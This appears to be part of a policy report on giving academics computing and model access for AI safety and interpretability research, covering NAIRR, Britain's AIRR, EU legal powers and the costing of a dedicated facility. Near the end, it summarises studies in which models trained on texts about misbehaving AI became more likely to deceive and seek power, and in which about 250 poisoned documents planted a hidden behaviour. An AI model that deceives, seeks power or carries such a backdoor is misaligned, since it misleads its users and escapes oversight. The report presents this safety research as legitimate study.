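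The agency and the developer could set up such a facility by contract, but criminal penalties like the Census Bureau's would need a law. Most likely, the government would build it and the companies would offer nothing worth studying. If they did take part, reviewing the results would be the next problem. A developer has a stake in the findings when it decides what counts as a trade secret, unlike a census official who checks whether a table could identify someone. Casper and colleagues want a process in which a developer can object to a specific request and someone else decides. The contract should add a deadline for objections and give researchers the right METR had to disclose that the company removed something and whether their findings depend on it.

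Governments could make the first step easier by asking for older models. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and much better open-weight models have appeared since, so a thief would gain little from its weights. Its design has probably lost some of its commercial value too. Anthropic could let outsiders run experiments on it at little risk, and they could finally check the "Texas" step on the model in which Anthropic found it.

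### Research access as a condition of purchase

Governments buy software from the companies whose models academics would like to study, so they could ask for research access in return. Microsoft has let governments inspect source code for Windows and other products in controlled rooms since the 2000s, largely to reassure them as customers. Huawei, also to protect its sales, paid for a centre in Britain where engineers with security clearance examined the code in its telecoms equipment.

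American law makes it difficult to impose such a condition. Federal agencies normally buy commercial software on the same licence terms as other customers, and purchasing rules have generally kept them from demanding technical information that the seller doesn't give the public, unless the seller agrees. A science agency could instead buy research access as a separate service, with a price per experiment and a list of permitted operations, rather than add a clause to a contract for office chatbots. Anderljung and colleagues suggest another trade, in which anyone who trains a model on public machines is expected to make it available to researchers. The same expectation could apply to a chip maker or AI company that shares the cost of a public supercomputer.

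The security requirements are the same as for a facility, but a contract also has to specify the model version. The board that oversaw Huawei's centre in Britain reported that it couldn't confirm that the code its engineers had examined was the code running in British networks. A developer could show researchers one model and sell the government another, perhaps without meaning to, since companies update their products often. The contract should require the developer to give both the same weights, record each change, and keep each version available to researchers for several years after it is no longer sold.

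A contract clause requiring research access would probably disappear during negotiations. The official who buys the software wants a good model soon and at a low price, and research access helps neither her nor her agency. If the company objects, she has good reason to drop the clause or to accept credits for the text interface and call that research access. A government could reduce this risk by putting the clause in the standard terms for all its agencies and defining access as the ability to read and change activations. Companies would then have to weigh protecting their secrets against losing all of the government's business instead of a single contract.

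### Legal powers

The European Union has gone furthest in legislating access to closed models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents it has received don't show whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

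An interpretability researcher could be one of those experts. But she would be answering the Commission's questions and have to protect the developer's confidential information, so she might not be able to publish what she finds. The Act gives academics no right to apply with their own questions.

The Commission might rarely use this power, because its officials need a legal reason to begin and staff with the expertise to question the developer's engineers. When it does use the power, it might accept too little access. A programming interface that returns only text would satisfy a narrow reading of "access", and the developer's lawyers could defend that reading. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* connects its categories of access, information and time to the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to give evaluators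 adequate resources. Specific standards for each category would make it harder for a company to provide only the minimum.

Security would depend on trusting people as much as machines. Casper and colleagues recommend borrowing from financial auditing. In the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board and follow its standards, and regulators can punish them for misusing what they learn or for having conflicts of interest. Experts appointed by the Commission could work under similar rules at the developer's offices, without making another copy of the weights.

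The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for academic access. It requires the largest online platforms to give data to vetted researchers who study risks to society. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks her independence, her security arrangements and her project. If a platform believes a request would expose trade secrets, it has 15 days to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give no independent body this role. A law on AI models could use the same procedure, but let researchers run experiments on the developer's servers instead of giving them copies of data.

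The United States has nothing comparable. A 2023 executive order required developers of certain large models to share test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new law would have to respect the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. But the Court also held that disclosure isn't a taking when a pesticide maker submits secret data to get a licence, knowing that the government may disclose them. A law would therefore be easier to defend in court if Congress tied research access to something that developers want, such as a licence or public contracts.

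Even a good law would be slow to help. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, but the detailed rules on researchers' access to data took effect only in October 2025, so a student who began a PhD when the law passed could have finished it before being able to apply for access.

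## What national computing programmes have delivered

A government can provide computers for studying open-weight models without asking any developer, though it can't hand out the weights of closed ones. The United States and the United Kingdom both have national programmes that provide such computing, and each has supported hundreds of projects. It is much harder to find out how many of those projects studied a model's internals.

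### The American plan and the pilot

The American programme is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020, and in January 2023 the study's task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the money would go to computing centres and companies in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years, so that researchers would always have some recent hardware. A separate operating body, costing $55–65 million a year, would handle applications, training and support.

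At Lenovo's prices and the staff costs assumed earlier, each round could buy about 4,500 B200 GPUs and run them for five years. Congress has not provided money on that scale. Instead, NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with contributed resources. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, which supplied computing, data, models and classroom tools.

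The pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators with these resources in its first 18 months, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 after two and a half years, so around 500 joined in the next 12 months, nearly twice as many per month as before. These totals are a poor measure of computing use, because a class that used a donated tool for one term counts as much as a team that spent weeks on a supercomputer.

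Researchers at American universities and non-profit organisations could apply, which helps safety groups outside academia. The first call for proposals, in early 2024, was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and its listed topics included interpretability. NSF and the Department of Energy then announced 35 projects, on subjects ranging from AI safety and deepfake detection to medical diagnosis and materials. Even a call with a safety theme supported much other research, and later calls were broader.

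The proposed CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it in 2023 and again in March 2025, but Congress had not passed it when NSF invited bids for an operations centre that September. Without a law of its own, the programme depends on what NSF can spare each year.

### An operations centre without machines

NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run NAIRR's operations with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The award, which the San Diego centre announced on 1 September 2026, is worth $35 million over five years. The San Diego centre will build a single website for applications, coordinate the organisations that supply machines, and train and support users. It will also gradually take over the pilot's work.

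None of the money may be spent on buying or running the machines researchers use for their projects. This follows the task force's plan, which also kept the operating body separate from the suppliers of computing. But the centre has only $7 million a year, about 12% of what the task force thought the operating body would need, and there is no funding for the $750 million rounds of hardware in the plan. NSF pays for some machines through other programmes, and the rest still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

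The centre could still be useful to interpretability researchers. Its whole budget would pay for about 45 people at $150,000 each, and even a few engineers who know how to split a large model across nodes would help groups that have GPUs but can't do this themselves. The University of California San Diego, which includes the new centre's lead institution, also runs the National Research Platform. If that network let users read a model's activations as well as its text output, NAIRR could send researchers there.

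NSF requires the centre to organise a forum of NAIRR users, who will elect a chair and a board. Interpretability researchers could ask this forum for nodes that keep a large model loaded, like NDIF's. But the centre can't hold competitions to select and fund new resources, so it would have to pass the request to NSF or persuade an existing supplier.

NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months, and may renew the award for another five years. The centre is to propose some of the criteria for success. GPU-hours by field and the number of projects that needed more GPUs than their university had would be more informative than the number of users or states reached, which would be the easy choice because the pilot already reports it.

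### Regional hubs, Nexus and Lux

In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and donors will work together to expand access to computing. If all of this money went on B200 servers, it would pay for about 600 GPUs for five years. If there were ten hubs, each would get 60 GPUs, enough to hold several copies of Mistral Large 4. The federal money alone may buy far fewer, because the programme also has to train people, but partners might pay for more.

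Regional hubs could reduce the inequality between universities that Allen and Taufer describe, but they could also spread GPUs across clusters too small for the largest experiments. For interpretability, one hub with 60 GPUs and fast connections between them is more useful than six colleges with ten GPUs each.

NSF does pay for some machines itself. It gave the Georgia Institute of Technology $20 million for Nexus, a supercomputer for AI and other science that the university planned to open in spring 2026. Georgia Tech may keep up to 10% of the time for its own researchers, and others apply through NSF. The design includes 10 petabytes of fast storage, which is generous for a university cluster, but saving activations from all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens would take 10.5 petabytes.

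The Department of Energy has more computing than NSF. Lux, its new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, so eight would just hold Mistral Large 4 at full precision. The chips should not be a serious obstacle, since Heithoff and colleagues got most of NDIF's software to work on AMD hardware with minor changes.

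At its established supercomputers, the Department doesn't charge researchers who publish their results, but recovers its costs from companies that keep their results private. It selects projects through competitions, mostly for large scientific problems. If the Department applies the same rules to the other half of Lux, a university group could study a model there for free, but would have to compete with fusion physicists and chemists whose work is closer to the Department's mission. AMD's share of the investment might also entitle the company to some of the computing time.

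### Two British supercomputers

Britain began by building two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which make up its AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU similar to the H100. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Nagar and Eaves equate the whole American pilot to 5,000 H100s, fewer GPUs than Isambard-AI has alone.

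Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the cost of the first stage at £250 million, while the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) puts it at £300 million. The government now expects to have invested about £350 million in the two machines by 2030. Running costs and later additions may explain some of the difference between these figures.

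The government has promised another £1 billion to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030. This is part of a commitment of up to £2 billion for public computing, which will also pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes a further £750 million machine for AIRR, due in 2030, with £400 million of its budget for specialised chips. The choice of chips matters for interpretability research because a chip that is very good at producing text may be awkward for reading and changing activations, and someone would have to adapt the research software to it.

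Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025. In its first year, it supported around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. That was fast for a public project of this size. In the international ranking of supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th place to 15th within a year, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Both machines are still as useful for studying a 70-billion-parameter model, but their falling ranks show how soon a government has to plan the next purchase.

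### What a British allocation would buy

Lloyd (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that AIRR is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small companies. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. In June 2026, the government's guidance listed three ways to apply.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | researchers in universities, companies and other organisations, especially first-time users | up to 10,000 | 3 months |
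| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator | larger projects, including fundamental research by research organisations | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |

A Gateway allocation is enough to run four or five GPUs constantly for three months. A typical academic already has about that many GPUs for a few days at a time, but on Isambard-AI she can also use many at once. Each GPU has 96 GB of memory, so 24 can hold Mistral Large 4, and the allocation would run the model on them for 17 days.

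A Gateway project's hours would also cover some substantial training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 H100-hours, so a project could train one and have time left for failed runs. If the software were as inefficient as in Draye and colleagues' experiment, the hours might run out before training finished.

Neither Gateway nor Innovator suits projects that need between 10,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and Rapid Access is for product development. The earlier example, training nine autoencoders for each of 80 layers, took 21,200 GPU-hours and so falls in this gap. The first Gemma Scope would too, at about 35,000 hours by the same method. A team could ask for more than it needs, but this is a poor way to run a shared machine. In any case, the deadline for Innovator had passed in January, five months before the government last updated the guidance.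 The government promised more routes for large projects as the service develops.

The requirement to benefit the UK also suits some kinds of research better than others. A start-up can point to jobs and sales, while the benefits of a published method for reading activations go to whoever uses it, many of whom will be in California. A British applicant can argue that her students learn valuable skills and that people in Britain use the models she studies too, but her case will look less direct than that of a company developing a blood test.

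### What the evaluation found

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated AIRR for the government to establish whether the programme had met its aims, such as better public access to computing (Contracts Finder, 2025). Salmon reports that the evaluation, published in November 2026, calls the speed of the set-up "remarkable". It found that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 universities.

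In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. About two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. This is encouraging for machines that had not been open long, but all the respondents had received free computing. Rejected applicants might have viewed the application process less favourably. Users also cannot easily tell what they would have done without AIRR. Some might have used their university's cluster and finished a few months later.

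The evaluation found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it covered, whereas the University of Bristol says that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both could be true, because the evaluation concentrates on the early phase and a programme can cope with an oversubscribed call by giving applicants fewer hours than they request. Bristol, which operates Isambard-AI, also has an interest in showing strong demand for it. But the evaluation ends with a warning that capacity is starting to limit use, particularly because of allocations through Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in technology start-ups and gives them computing.

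A few dozen start-ups could fill the machine. If all of Isambard-AI's GPUs ran every hour of the year, they would provide

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours

The University of Bristol says Prima Mente, which is developing a blood test for dementia, has access to a million of these through the fund. Forty-eight allocations of that size would take up the whole machine for a year, so the government can't give as much to many other companies without taking time from universities. By June 2026 the fund had helped six companies with computing, according to *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*.

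### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report estimates that Britain's public investments in AI computing return £6 for every £1 spent. Isambard-AI had been fully open for only 16 months when the report came out, so most of this return must be a forecast.

The result depends heavily on how much of the benefit would have occurred anyway. Suppose a benefit of £6 includes everything the users achieved, with or without public machines:

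return due to the programme = £6 × share of the benefit that needed the programme

The programme would then break even if one-sixth of the benefit depended on it. That threshold is easy to meet for a project that had no other computing, but harder for a company that could have rented GPUs. If the £6 already excludes benefits that would have occurred without the programme, the case for it is much stronger.

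The return also depends on which costs are counted. If a study uses £1 of public computing and £2 of researchers' time to produce £6 of benefits, it returns six times the computing cost but only twice the total cost. A government that relies on the higher ratio could buy more GPUs when it needs to fund more researchers' salaries.

For comparison, London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 per £1 for that older, CPU-only machine, which some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees called the "wrong bet". ARCHER2 may have been a poor choice for AI and still have served climate scientists and engineers very well. But the two ratios are too sensitive to their assumptions to show that the government should have bought more CPUs. They are also of little help in assessing the case for safety research, because its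 main benefit would be preventing accidents, which company sales and patent counts hardly measure.

### An implausible estimate of demand

In another report for the government, the consultancy Technopolis estimated Britain's current demand for computing at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and predicted that it would reach 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to Salmon.

These numbers can't be right if they describe actual use. An H100 running nonstop provides 8,760 hours a year, so 33–40 billion hours would occupy 3.8–4.6 million of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had just over 15 million in January. Britain would then be using at least a quarter of the world's AI computing.

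The report's other findings point to a much lower figure for demand. It estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of current British demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours. Isambard-AI and Dawn together can provide at most 57 million, even if Dawn's GPUs are counted as H100s. Other national machines add to this, but not nearly enough to reach the required total, which is 87 times as large. If 57 million hours were 15% of demand, the total would be around 380 million hours a year, or 43,000 H100s in constant use, which is a rough figure but a possible one.

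The forecast for 2031 is less realistic. It would take 126 million H100s, more than eight times the world's stock at the start of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of power use, they would draw about 84 gigawatts, well above Britain's peak electricity demand. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* cites a projection that the country could be 5 gigawatts short of the computing it needs by 2030, and that public-sector demand could reach 0.2 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but not by enough to close this gap.

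The totals may contain an error in the units, or "demand" may include everything people would like to run if it cost them nothing. In either case, a government shouldn't use them to decide how many GPUs to buy. The predicted growth, about thirtyfold in five years, may be less affected by such an error. If that prediction is right, even a twentyfold expansion of AIRR would leave national machines with a smaller share of the total than they have now.

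Almost half of users in the survey behind the report run their work on local or private clusters, while national facilities account for just under a third of academic computing use. Technopolis notes that users of national facilities were probably more likely to respond, so the facilities' true share may be lower. Improving university clusters might therefore help some researchers sooner than building a new supercomputer.

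### The European Union, Switzerland, Canada and California

European countries buy supercomputers jointly through an organisation called EuroHPC. Academics can apply for time on them, which is free for civilian research they publish. EuroHPC also supports a network of "AI factories", which combine machines with advice and have separate application routes for start-ups and small companies. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

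RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026) contrasts two ways for a country to use government-owned computing. Britain emphasises domestic control and rapid growth in capacity, while the Netherlands builds its national computing into shared European facilities. Sharing has an advantage for a field as small as interpretability, because a single European service that kept several large models loaded would have more users than any one of 27 national services and would leave fewer GPUs idle.

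The Swiss national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 GH200 chips. Public researchers used it to train the Apertus language models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In 2025 they published the weights, training methods, checkpoints, and tools to reconstruct the training data. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes at least 3.5 million H100-hours at half of peak speed, or nearly a month on every GPU in Isambard-AI.

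That is a lot of computing for a model that is weaker than the best open-weight ones. But researchers can ask when in training a behaviour appeared or which texts taught it, questions that weights alone can't answer. Alps therefore helped with the second shortage as well as the first. Apertus gives outsiders a large model with more of its training history than most companies publish, although it doesn't give them access to the internals of Claude or GPT. Later studies can use it without repeating the 3.5 million hours of computing.

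Canada announced a strategy worth 2 billion Canadian dollars in December 2024. It provides up to 700 million to encourage companies to build data centres, up to 1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to 300 million to help small and medium-sized companies pay for computing. Academics benefit mainly from the public supercomputers. The fund that helps companies pay for computing offers academics little unless a company wants to work with them.

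A California AI safety law of September 2025 directs a group of experts to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. The law asks for a report by 1 January 2027. It provides no money for the group or the machines, and CalCompute has so far delivered no computing to researchers.

### Different aims

These programmes would probably rank the same application differently, because their governments want different things from them.

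| Programme | Public funding | What researchers get | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million for its operations centre; other budgets pay for machines | time, credits and tools from public and private partners | discovery, a trained workforce, wider use of AI resources, and interpretability, security and trust |
| US regional hubs | $100 million | shared regional computing, once the hubs exist | scientific discovery and a trained workforce |
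| Lux | the Department of Energy shares the cost with AMD | part of a machine with over 4,000 GPUs | scientific discovery |
| AIRR | about £350 million by 2030 for two machines, and £1 billion for expansion | time on nearly 6,500 GPUs | AI innovation and economic growth |
| CalCompute | none so far | nothing yet | safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI |

NAIRR's aims explicitly include interpretability, but it has no budget for machines of its own. AIRR has thousands of GPUs, and the UK government presents it mainly as a way to help the economy. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* argues for a "more strategic and outcomes focused approach" to public computing, which could help or hurt interpretability. Safety researchers will do worse than under a competition based on scientific merit if an "outcome" means a product or a new company, but they could do much better if the government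 names safer AI as an outcome.

A written aim has limited effect unless it changes who gets the GPUs. NAIRR achieved this to some extent in its first call, when it sought work on trustworthy AI. The operations centre has a broader task, and according to Bruch, one of its leaders describes it as specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, which is about using AI to do science rather than studying how AI works. Both kinds of research need GPUs, and a biologist's project may well be more valuable than a new autoencoder. But if they compete for the same GPU hours, the goal of interpretability should carry some weight in the allocation.

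### How much reached safety research

The available totals are not enough to reliably count interpretability projects. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects but doesn't break them down by subject, and Salmon's account of the British evaluation breaks down AIRR's projects by type of institution.

A count of projects could mislead because projects vary widely in how much computing they use. Ten small interpretability projects could easily use less than one language model for Welsh and Gaelic. Bristol describes three projects that used 50,000, 180,000 and more than half a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and Prima Mente has access to a million. These four are 0.4% of the machine's roughly 1,000 projects, but their combined total of at least 1.73 million hours equals 3.6% of the most it could provide in a year.

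There is good evidence that public machines have made some safety research possible. Two of the ten projects Bristol presents involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with priority access to AIRR. The university picked these ten to show how varied the work is, so it doesn't follow that a fifth of the computing went to safety.

In one of the two, Geodesic Research tested whether training a model on texts about dangerous AI makes it behave badly. The team trained language models from scratch, adding to the training data invented news, research articles and fiction in which AI systems behaved well or badly. Models trained on the bad examples were more likely to deceive and seek power. Good examples had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. OpenAI has since used the team's texts in its own experiments, so a developer has benefited from research on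 a public machine.

The other study, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents an attacker must add to the training data to plant a hidden behaviour. About 250 were enough for models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, although many people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. Training one model of that size on 260 billion tokens takes around 11,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed, which is more than a Gateway allocation, and the researchers trained dozens of models.

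Both studies needed to change the training data, which no company lets academics do with its best models. The researchers tested how the changes affected a model's behaviour, so neither study was mainly about interpretability. Someone could now look inside the same models to find out how 0.1% of the data had such a large effect, using only a small fraction of the computing the studies used.

The Institute also supports research through the Alignment Project, which it started with partners in July 2025. The project began with over £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million and includes interpretability among its subjects. Successful applicants can receive computing as well as money, as the *AI+MPS* report recommended. People who know the field judge the applications, whereas an AIRR panel may have to compare an interpretability project with one from an unrelated field, such as dairy farming.

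The clearest case in the United States is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), for which the National Science Foundation paid $9 million outside the NAIRR pilot. That is about a quarter of the budget of NAIRR's new operations centre. NDIF's users don't have to win a general competition for each experiment.

A small share of the computing these programmes already have would make a difference to academic interpretability research. One percent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is about 477,000 GPU-hours. By the earlier estimates, that is enough to train the equivalent of the first Gemma Scope 13 times, or a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B more than 120 times. Even if real runs took several times as long as estimated, this would be far more computing than most academic groups could hope to use, and Britain wouldn't have to buy more GPUs to provide it.

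## What a public facility for safety research would have to provide

One percent of a national supercomputer would let interpretability researchers train many autoencoders, but they still couldn't experiment on a trillion-parameter model at short notice, because the model has to be in memory already when they start. A facility for safety research would therefore need machines for both tasks, along with storage, stable versions of models and engineers to help users.

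### What the facility would contain

Each node should have enough memory to hold the largest open-weight models, because experiments that span several nodes are slower and harder to program. Britain already has such nodes in Zenith, the Cambridge supercomputer that replaced Dawn in the national programme in October 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD GPUs per node, each with 288 GiB of memory. Together they have enough memory for Mistral Large 4 and a short experiment.

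A buyer should check a server's usable memory by loading a model onto it. The British retailer Scan's product page, *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*, lists 2.1 TB of memory in the server's name and 2.3 TB in its specifications. The weights of Mistral Large 4 alone take up 2.1 TB, so if the lower figure is the usable memory, they would leave no room for activations. With either figure, computing gradients for a model of this size needs at least two servers, with fast connections between them.

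Some of these nodes should keep a pool of models loaded, as NDIF does, so that researchers who work in short steps can share them. With two copies of each model, one could handle quick requests while the other records activations for a longer experiment, and the service could continue if a node failed. The pool should cover several model families, since users of the German trial service asked Heithoff and colleagues for a way to switch models during a session. At night, the copies could generate activations for researchers who want to train autoencoders.

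Training should run on a separate batch partition, where jobs queue and then run unattended for days. It can use cheaper GPUs, because two H200s hold a 70-billion-parameter model. A few of its nodes should be available during the day for interactive sessions, for experiments that need unusual software and can't run on a shared copy. Zenith offers such sessions but deducts them from the project's allocation, including the time a researcher spends thinking. This discourages waste but is hard on beginners. A facility could give each project some free interactive hours and close sessions after half an hour of inactivity.

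Ten petabytes of storage would be a reasonable start. That would hold a billion tokens of activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model for each of 200 projects, plus five sets of the same length that each cover all 80 layers. The facility could delete activations after three months unless someone asks to keep them, because it can generate them again. It should keep the trained autoencoders, which are much smaller and more useful to others.

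The facility should also keep the exact version of every model that users have studied, with its tokenizer and the software that ran it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a failed replication is due to a flaw in the original finding or a change in the model. A hundred models the size of Mistral Large 4 would take up 210 TB, only 2% of the facility's storage. Researchers also need checkpoints from training to find out when a behaviour appeared, and a hundred checkpoints of the larger Apertus model would take up only 14 TB.

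The facility would need engineers to get new models running, adapt the software and help users split their jobs across GPUs. Heithoff and colleagues had to find by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed, and they planned regular check-ins and live support for their users. On Zenith, researchers install their own Python packages, and the standard PyTorch launcher doesn't yet work across several nodes. Someone experienced can work around this in an afternoon, but 200 projects shouldn't each have to work around it separately.

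### A hypothetical size

Suppose the facility supports 200 projects a year and each uses 20,000 GPU-hours on the batch partition. If those machines do useful work 70% of the time, the facility needs

200 × 20,000 ÷ (8,760 × 0.7) ≈ 652 GPUs

A pool of five models with a trillion parameters each adds 80 GPUs, since the pool has two copies of each model and each copy runs on a node with eight GPUs. The total is 732 GPUs, about 18% of the number in Lux and 13% of that in Isambard-AI.

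The result depends mostly on the hours per project. The purchase price in the table covers only servers. It is based on Lenovo's prices for H200 servers for batch work and B300 servers for the pool.

| GPU-hours per project | Batch GPUs | Total with pool | Share of Lux's GPU count | Servers, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 163 | 243 | 6% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 326 | 406 | 10% | 24 |
| 20,000 | 652 | 732 | 18% | 41 |
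| 50,000 | 1,631 | 1,711 | 43% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 3,262 | 3,342 | 84% | 170 |

Most projects wouldn't need 20,000 hours. The study of autoencoder benchmarks described earlier took an estimated 1,300 to 2,400 hours, including failed runs. But 200 projects would average 20,000 hours if 150 of them used 5,000 each and the other 50 used 65,000 each. The large projects would then use 81% of the time, so the facility's size depends on how many large projects it accepts.

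Two hundred safety projects a year may be optimistic for one country. Only 29 researchers applied for the German trial. Dawn supported over 350 projects as part of the national programme, according to Cambridge University Hospitals, but these came from many fields. A government could buy half the batch partition first and the rest when there is a queue. Utilisation is also uncertain, and the same projects would need 913 batch GPUs at 50% utilisation or 537 at 85%.

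A GPU-hour also provides more computing on a newer chip. If the 20,000 hours are H100-hours, as in most published estimates, B200s could do the work in half the time. Forty-one B200 servers would then replace 82 H200 servers and cost $23 million instead of $33 million. But small experiments often can't use a faster chip fully, and a facility with half as many GPUs can run fewer of them at once. The budget below uses H200s.

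### What it would cost

| Item | Purchase, $ million | Yearly cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 82 servers with eight H200s for batch work | 32.6 | |
| 10 servers with eight B300s for the pool | 7.9 | |
| Maintenance of these servers | | 4.9 |
| Power and cooling | | 2.0 |
| Data-centre space | | 1.6 |
| Storage and network | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Secure tier | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 28 staff | | 4.2 |
| Allowance of 30% for price rises | 15.2 | |
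| Total | 65.8 | 14.4 |

Server prices and running costs are based on Lenovo's 2026 figures. The other figures are assumptions. Ten petabytes of storage would cost $3 million and the network $4 million, with yearly upkeep of 12% for both. Staff would cost $150,000 each. Twelve would run the machines, six would handle applications and security, and ten engineers would help users. With 200 projects, those ten engineers could give each project about two weeks a year.

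The secure tier adds two B300 servers and four employees. It also needs separate storage and networking and a locked room, which together cost as much as the two servers. It would suit risky experiments on open-weight models. Protecting a company's closed weights against state hackers would cost far more.

Together, the servers would draw about 0.8 megawatts before cooling. This estimate uses Lenovo's figure for the H200 servers and NVIDIA's figure of 14 kilowatts for a server with eight B300s. Exxact, a supplier, gives 15.5 kilowatts for its own version. The site should have spare power capacity, because the next generation of GPUs will probably draw more.

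The allowance for price rises is large because server prices are unusually unstable. In October 2025, Exxact offered a server with eight B300s for $413,000. Lenovo's price in 2026 was $786,000, although the two servers aren't identical. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a newspaper report from the United Arab Emirates, describes suppliers demanding 25–30% more at delivery than they had agreed months earlier, and sometimes 45%. A 45% increase would add $7.6 million to the cost of the facility. A government might get a fixed price by paying a deposit, but it should check with suppliers before it announces the number of GPUs.

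The facility could also buy a rack for the pool in which 72 GPUs work as one large machine. With B300-generation chips, such a rack costs $6–6.5 million, according to a source quoted by Tom's Hardware, which is less than the price of ten separate servers. The same source puts racks from the next generation, Vera Rubin, at $5–7 million, including about $1 million of storage. Quotes of up to $8.8 million are for Rubin Ultra, the generation after that. But a fault in the rack could make every loaded model unavailable at once, whereas separate servers tend to fail one at a time.

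The whole facility would cost about $138 million over five years, or $138,000 per project per year. Neither renting the machine time nor owning the servers is clearly cheaper. At the median prices that Sarı found in November 2026, renting 4 million H200-hours on demand and ten reserved B300 servers would cost $22 million a year. Owning those servers would also cost about $22 million a year, including the network, staff and the allowance for price rises.

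The pool is the part most worth buying rather than renting, because it runs all day. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a server from $40,228 a month, so renting ten would cost $4.8 million a year. Buying ten costs $7.9 million, plus $1.4 million a year to run them, and becomes cheaper than renting in under two and a half years. At Sarı's median price for reserved GPUs, which is lower, that takes almost four years.

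Renting is also less flexible than it may seem. Only 10% of the B300 listings in Sarı's index were confirmed as available, though many of the others may have been available too. Established suppliers now ask for multi-year contracts and larger down payments, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60% in a year. A government that signs a five-year lease takes on much of the risk of ownership but does not own the machine when the lease ends.

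### What counts as safety research

To decide which projects qualify as safety research, the facility should ask applicants which claim about a model's safety their results could confirm or refute. Developing a method would qualify if the method helps to test such claims. A strict definition, such as "studies of a model's internals", would be easy to apply, but it would exclude the experiments on training data that have produced some of the best results on Isambard-AI. A loose one, such as "work that makes AI more reliable", would admit almost any attempt to build a better product. The facility should also turn down projects whose main effect would be to make models more capable, as the Center for AI Safety does.

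Safety researchers who apply to general programmes have to describe their work as something else. The British government's *AI open access call* for large projects in 2026 gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medicine and quantum technology. An interpretability researcher could apply under scientific discovery, which included new algorithms and software tools. But reviewers scored how well each project matched the priorities, and a proposal to find out why a chatbot deceives people might well have scored lower than one on new battery materials.

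### Small grants and large ones

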